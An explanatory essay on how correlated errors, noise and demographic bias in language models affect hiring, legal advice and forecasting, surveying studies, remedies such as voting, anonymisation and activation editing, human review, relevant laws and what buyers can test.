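Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether models make the same mistakes. When two models both get a question wrong and there are three wrong answers, random guessing would lead them to the same one a third of the time. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

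Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so well-informed people might also choose the same ones. The study did not test how often people do this.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, almost nobody would miss out everywhere, since 0.75²⁰ is 0.3%. If all of them used one model, 75% would. When each firm picked a model at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion but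 far from all of it. (Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.)

The same study found that a monoculture can help applicants in other ways. Firms usually keep looking until they fill a vacancy, so a shared model affects who gets the jobs more than how many people get them. In a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 single vacancies, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending many applications also gave less of an advantage. Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about 7 times as likely to find work when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. The firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest models from several companies.

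### How many opinions are ten models worth?

An organisation might ask several models for a decision and take the average, as an insurer might with several underwriters. If *N* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, their average is as good as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. When *ρ* is 0, ten judges are worth ten. When it is 1, they are worth one.

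*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between runs of the same model, in families including Mistral, GLM4 and Llama. By the formula, ten runs are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more runs can never raise that above about 1.5 (1/0.68). A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. Using different models may add little more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors, so a user who consulted three of them got barely more than one independent opinion.

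Even these correlations can understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 leading models in its pool were wrong on 3.3% of questions. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs had predicted 0.11%. The gap remained when the pool contained only one model from each company. Some of these questions are presumably hard for any model, but a company that relied on a vote among the models would still get no warning that the answer was wrong.

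Another common safeguard is to have one model check another's work. Two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ will both accept a false statement with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 4% of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share only to 8.2%, whereas lowering each model's error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

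The two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 open models by reading their verdicts from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, it was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A buyer choosing a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

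The pattern also appears when models act as traders. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. If that holds elsewhere, monoculture may increase as models improve, even if the number of vendors does not fall.

### The same contract, opposite advice

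Different models do not always give the same advice. John Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, and Matthew Krzus asked five models whether a client should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the client can fully compensate the other side. Rizner describes the results for Vanderbilt Law School. The models gave advice 158,388 times across the whole experiment. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%.

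All five models calculated that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001. Rizner thinks they may differ in their values rather than their arithmetic. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that one ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages, and the models' answers seem to divide the same way.

This helps reconcile the study with the research on shared errors. Kim and colleagues used questions with a correct answer, and models trained on similar text may well pick up the same misconceptions. The question of whether to keep an unprofitable promise has no agreed answer, so the models' advice may depend more on each developer's training choices.

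GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were both very consistent, but they differed from each other, so a client's outcome depended arbitrarily on which one their law firm had bought. Differences in general severity are a large part of the noise among human judges, and here a similar difference exists between products. A purchasing department may choose between them without knowing that it is making a legal decision.

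Instructions did not predictably make the models' advice more alike. When told to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 advised breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 21 points less often, and GPT-5 still did so 100% of the time. A clause fixing the compensation in advance made the models more willing to recommend a breach, by 8.9 points on average. Earlier experiments had found the same effect in people.

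If every firm in an industry buys the same model, they all repeat its mistakes, but if they buy different models, the outcome of value judgments can depend on which model a firm bought.

### Is one system easier to correct?

A shared system also has an advantage, because someone can find its bias once and correct it for everyone. An employer with 400 recruiters has 400 sets of habits to discover and change, and each new recruiter brings another.

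Bias is easier to find in one system than in many people. Kline and colleagues had to send 83,000 applications to identify 23 discriminating companies. Pymetrics only had to run its software to test 939 people against 495 models, which produced about 465,000 decisions. No researcher could ask human recruiters to make that many decisions, and the recruiters would not answer the same way twice. The results also show where to start correcting the bias, since about 19 of the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 80% of the affected applications.

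The pymetrics case also shows how much this advantage depends on people using it well. The company was already trying to remove bias from every model it built, and outside researchers it had funded confirmed that seven of its models had been trained under a constraint meant to do so. It had also audited the results, but the disparities remained because the audit pooled all the jobs. New York City's official guidance on bias audits appears to allow the same method.

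Finding a bias also doesn't show how to remove it. "We can't fix a disparity if we don't know what's causing it," Dan Jurafsky, another of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). A vendor could equalise the selection rates by giving one group a lower pass mark, but it would then be treating people with the same score differently. The phrase "one system" can also be misleading, since pymetrics had hundreds of models, each trained for a particular client and needing its own test.

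Language models are harder to correct in some ways. An employer that rents a model from a developer usually can't retrain it, and the developer's next update may undo any improvement the employer has made through instructions. A language model may also need several runs per file before an auditor can tell bias from noise, whereas Pymetrics' models always return the same score for the same game results. If a developer over-corrects a bias, every employer using the model inherits the new one.

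Some mistakes will not show up in any comparison of selection rates. If a screen rejects good applicants from every group equally, the employer never sees how those applicants would have performed. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random sample of applicants through the screen and see how they perform, because the work changes faster than the algorithm.

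## What makes AI decisions steadier or fairer

A company whose AI agent is inconsistent or biased can change the software that runs the model, repeat each decision, hide some information from the model, or have a person check the result. Most of these remedies help with only one fault, and a few make errors harder to notice.

### Identical output for identical input

Server software that always adds numbers in the same order, such as Thinking Machines Lab's, can remove much of the noise, but it is slower. In the company's test, a small model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the repeatable version. SGLang's developers later reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

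Repeatable output helps when someone disputes a decision, because the company can rerun the case and get the same answer. It also makes a paired-name audit easier to interpret. If identical applications always get identical answers, any difference within a pair must come from the name.

The answers don't get better, and a slightly different covering letter might still change a decision. An agent's search results can also change between runs, and an employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't choose the server software.

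### Taking a vote

A company can also run each case several times and take the majority decision. If a model is right about a case with probability *p* in each run, the chance that most of *n* runs are right (for an odd *n*) is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*.

| Chance of being right in one run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
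|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% |

Voting helps when the model is right more often than not, but it makes a model that is usually wrong more reliably wrong. In the last row, two separate runs agree 58% of the time, while two separate 25-run votes agree 97% of the time. Measured only by consistency, this would be a large improvement, even though the votes nearly always agree on the wrong answer.

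More votes can lower a company's overall accuracy. Suppose it has 100 cases, and the model is right 90% of the time on 80 of them and 30% of the time on the other 20. With one run per case, the model gets about 78 right. Five runs per case raise that to about 83, but 25 runs lower it to about 80, because by then the model gets almost all of those 20 wrong.

How the votes split may be more useful than the verdict. If the model judges a case five times and is 50% likely to say yes each time, the votes split three to two 62% of the time. If it is 90% likely to say yes, they do so only 8% of the time. A company could send the three-to-two splits to a person, which would catch many close calls but none of the cases in which the model makes the same mistake every time.

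Taking a vote across five runs costs about five times as much as a single run. If the agent issues refunds, the vote has to happen before any refund is sent, or the customer could be refunded up to five times. Voting also doesn't help if the software always gives the same answer to the same request, because all five votes will be identical.

To remove the effect of an irrelevant detail, such as which applicant comes first, a company has to change that detail between runs, because repeating the same request isn't enough. For example, it can compare two applicants in both orders and treat them as tied if the winner changes. This also matters for fairness tests. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were as important as the demographic effects the researchers wanted to measure.

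### Asking the model to be fair

The easiest way to reduce group bias is to instruct the model not to discriminate. This works well in simple tests, but the gaps between groups came back when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details about the employer.

Rewording the instructions may not make AI decisions much fairer. Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues put names from four demographic groups on identical résumés and had GPT, Llama, Qwen and Phi models rank them (*Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*). White women's names came first in 40% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and Black men's names came last in 35%. The pattern persisted under all eight wordings of the instructions. A request for "blind evaluation" reduced the differences most but did not remove them.

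Changing the task so that the models scored each résumé separately had a larger effect. The groups' average scores then differed by less than one point out of 100, though even small differences can decide who makes a shortlist. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found no general advantage for separate scoring. It tested 18 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on résumés for jobs in Singapore. When models compared each résumé with a neutral version, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. When models scored résumés one at a time, the groups' chances of getting the top score for a job differed by 6.3 points.

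Tan and colleagues also asked the models to explain each decision before making it, and both differences rose slightly, to 7.2 points. The increase may be due to chance, since some models improved and others got worse, but there was no sign of a reliable benefit.

### Removing names

Many employers delete names from applications before anyone reads them. This prevents a model from reacting to the name itself, but much of the information a name conveys often appears elsewhere in the application.

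AI-written applications are particularly hard to anonymize. In the Bocconi experiment, a program identified the assigned gender in 81% of AI-written résumés after the researchers had deleted direct references to it. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) got similar results in German, where most job titles have male and female forms. They combined 30 real job-seekers' profiles with 40 names, had several models write the résumés, then removed the names and merged the male and female forms of words. A simple program still identified the gender of the original name in 82.5% of résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% by Qwen3 8B, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

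The strongest clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini preferred *Fachmann* and Gemini preferred *Profi*. A recruiter would probably see nothing wrong with any of these words. But the program could hardly tell German from Turkish names, so removing names may hide ethnicity better than gender in this kind of text. Leininger and colleagues also point out that even if a signal can be recovered, an employer's system won't necessarily use it.

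Wording can also reveal a person's gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) replaced names and gendered pronouns in letters for applicants to a medical training programme. Language models could still identify the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. Masking the most revealing words reduced accuracy only to 60%.

Hobbies and languages can reveal even more about applicants' ethnicity and gender. Tan and colleagues created 4,000 résumés without names. The job-related content was identical, but the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies differed. Both the models and 32 human volunteers identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. The models tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men over those with details associated with Malay and Indian applicants. The researchers deliberately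 chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less.

The same experiment suggests a better way to anonymise. Gemini 3 Flash could no longer identify ethnicity when the researchers removed the list of languages, or gender when they removed hobbies, activities and volunteering. Employers could therefore leave out these sections unless the job requires them, though applicants might lose a chance to show a relevant skill.

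*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that anonymising résumés removes only part of the gender gap in AI salary estimates. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek and Llama, estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Estimates for the male versions averaged 1% to 3% higher. A smaller test separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of descriptions such as "technical" or "understanding". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. If the gap were $900, removing them would leave between $360 and $600. The researchers added the gendered descriptions themselves, so the proportions would differ for real applicants.

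*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that removing names and pronouns had little effect on adverse impact in its pool of applicants. The remaining gap isn't necessarily discrimination, because real applicants also differ in their qualifications.

### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks left clues about race and gender in the application and tried to stop the model from using them. A model represents text as vectors, which it updates in a series of stages called layers. The researchers gave the model texts that signalled different races and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to race. They did the same for gender.

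While the model reads an application, the software moves each vector to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Here **v** is the original vector, **u** is the direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average −1, so the midpoint is 1. The software would change an application's value from 2.5 to 1. It would not change anything at right angles to that direction, which ideally includes the applicant's experience and skills.

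Karvonen and Marks tested this on four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Before the edit, gaps reached 11 percentage points. Afterward, they were typically less than 1 point and always less than 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue was membership of a university's alumni group.

The models lost some general ability, with scores on a broad test of knowledge falling by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger version of Gemma 3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint damaged Gemma 3 so badly that it could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier attempt by other researchers on two small models, which removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the request changed.

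This is the most effective of the tested remedies for group bias, but few buyers can use it because it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which developers of commercial models such as GPT and Claude don't give their customers. The experiment covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, so bias by age, disability or other traits would need separate tests. The edit also can't remove a disparity that comes from differences in qualifications.

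### A person who checks the advice

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct biased AI advice. The researchers recruited 528 people online and gave them four minutes per job to choose three of five applicants. Two applicants were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified, so anyone who ruled out the fifth had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers made up the AI's recommendations, basing the moderate level of bias on three real embedding models. These are the results for well-paid jobs.

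| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Always favours white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours non-white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Always favours non-white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants chose evenly on their own, but when given biased advice, they copied moderate bias almost exactly and corrected extreme bias only slightly. Some followed the advice even though they called it poor.

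The participants were not necessarily recruiters, and the four qualified applicants were equally good, so following the AI did not mean choosing a weaker one. Reviewers might resist the AI more if it favored a weaker applicant. But a model's group bias has the most effect when applicants are similarly qualified, and in this experiment human review did little to correct it.

According to the university's page, bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test. The evidence for this is weak, because the order of the tasks had some effect overall but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. An employer could instead ask reviewers to record their own choice before they see the AI's. The experiment did not test this step, which would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

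The way a company describes its AI may also affect how carefully people check its work. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) describes an experiment in which researchers gave managers in personnel and finance five documents with deliberate errors and said the author was an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI colleague called Alex-3. Across all the managers, the differences in how many errors they found were too small to be statistically significant. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, made the result sound more general than it was by reporting that managers found fewer errors when they believed an AI "employee" had written the document.

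The effect appeared only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that these managers were about 16% worse at detecting errors when the work was attributed to an AI employee instead of an AI tool. They were also more likely to ask for someone else to check the work. The analysis used 813 responses, so if the same 23% share applied, this group had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each supposed author. Another study would need to confirm an effect found in so few people.

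Emma Wiles, who led the research, recommends making one named person responsible for each agent's mistakes. This costs a company little, so it needn't wait for stronger evidence before doing it.

### Laws and lawsuits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. According to Bamgbelu and colleagues, the city had detected one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found 17. A tool that disadvantages a group in some jobs can still pass a bias audit that pools all jobs.

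The main American court case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by companies that used its software. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. That ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminated.

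A vendor's liability doesn't remove the buyer's. Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, told Dunham that the company doing the hiring faces the legal risk.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so their providers have to show that the systems meet the Act's requirements and monitor them after sale. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Buyers in the EU will need to check which date applies to their system.

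### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer should first ask for repeated runs of its own cases, with the model, settings and software it will use. Five runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. An agent that fails a task one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row, but only a 12% chance of passing twenty. The vendor should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

The next thing to ask for is paired cases that differ only in a name, the order of the files or the wording of the request, with some exact duplicates to measure noise. The number of pairs matters. If a share *d* of *n* pairs get two different decisions, the margin of error on the gap between the groups is about

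2√(*d* / *n*)

If decisions differ in 6% of pairs, a test of 200 pairs has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, too wide to detect the gap of about 2 points that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes 2,400 pairs. Vendors may not volunteer their margin of error, since even researchers often leave it out. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson and colleagues found that 75% of results on the fairness of hiring tools came without any estimate of variability.

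The buyer should ask for separate selection rates for each position and a list of the positions that had too few applicants to test. The buyer should also ask for the unfavourable results, which IntelliVision must keep under its settlement.

Finally, the staff the agent would replace should take the same test, with some files repeated weeks later. Two files that differ only in the name should go to different employees, so that nobody recognises the pair. If people will review the agent's advice, the company should also test them with that advice in front of them.

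This will measure human noise well, but it will detect group bias only if the bias is large. Ten recruiters who judge 60 files each produce 300 pairs of judgments. If two recruiters disagree about 30% of files, the margin of error is about 6 points. The average racial gap among large American employers was about 2 points. A single company can therefore often show that an agent is more consistent than its staff, but it will rarely have enough data to show that the agent is less biased.
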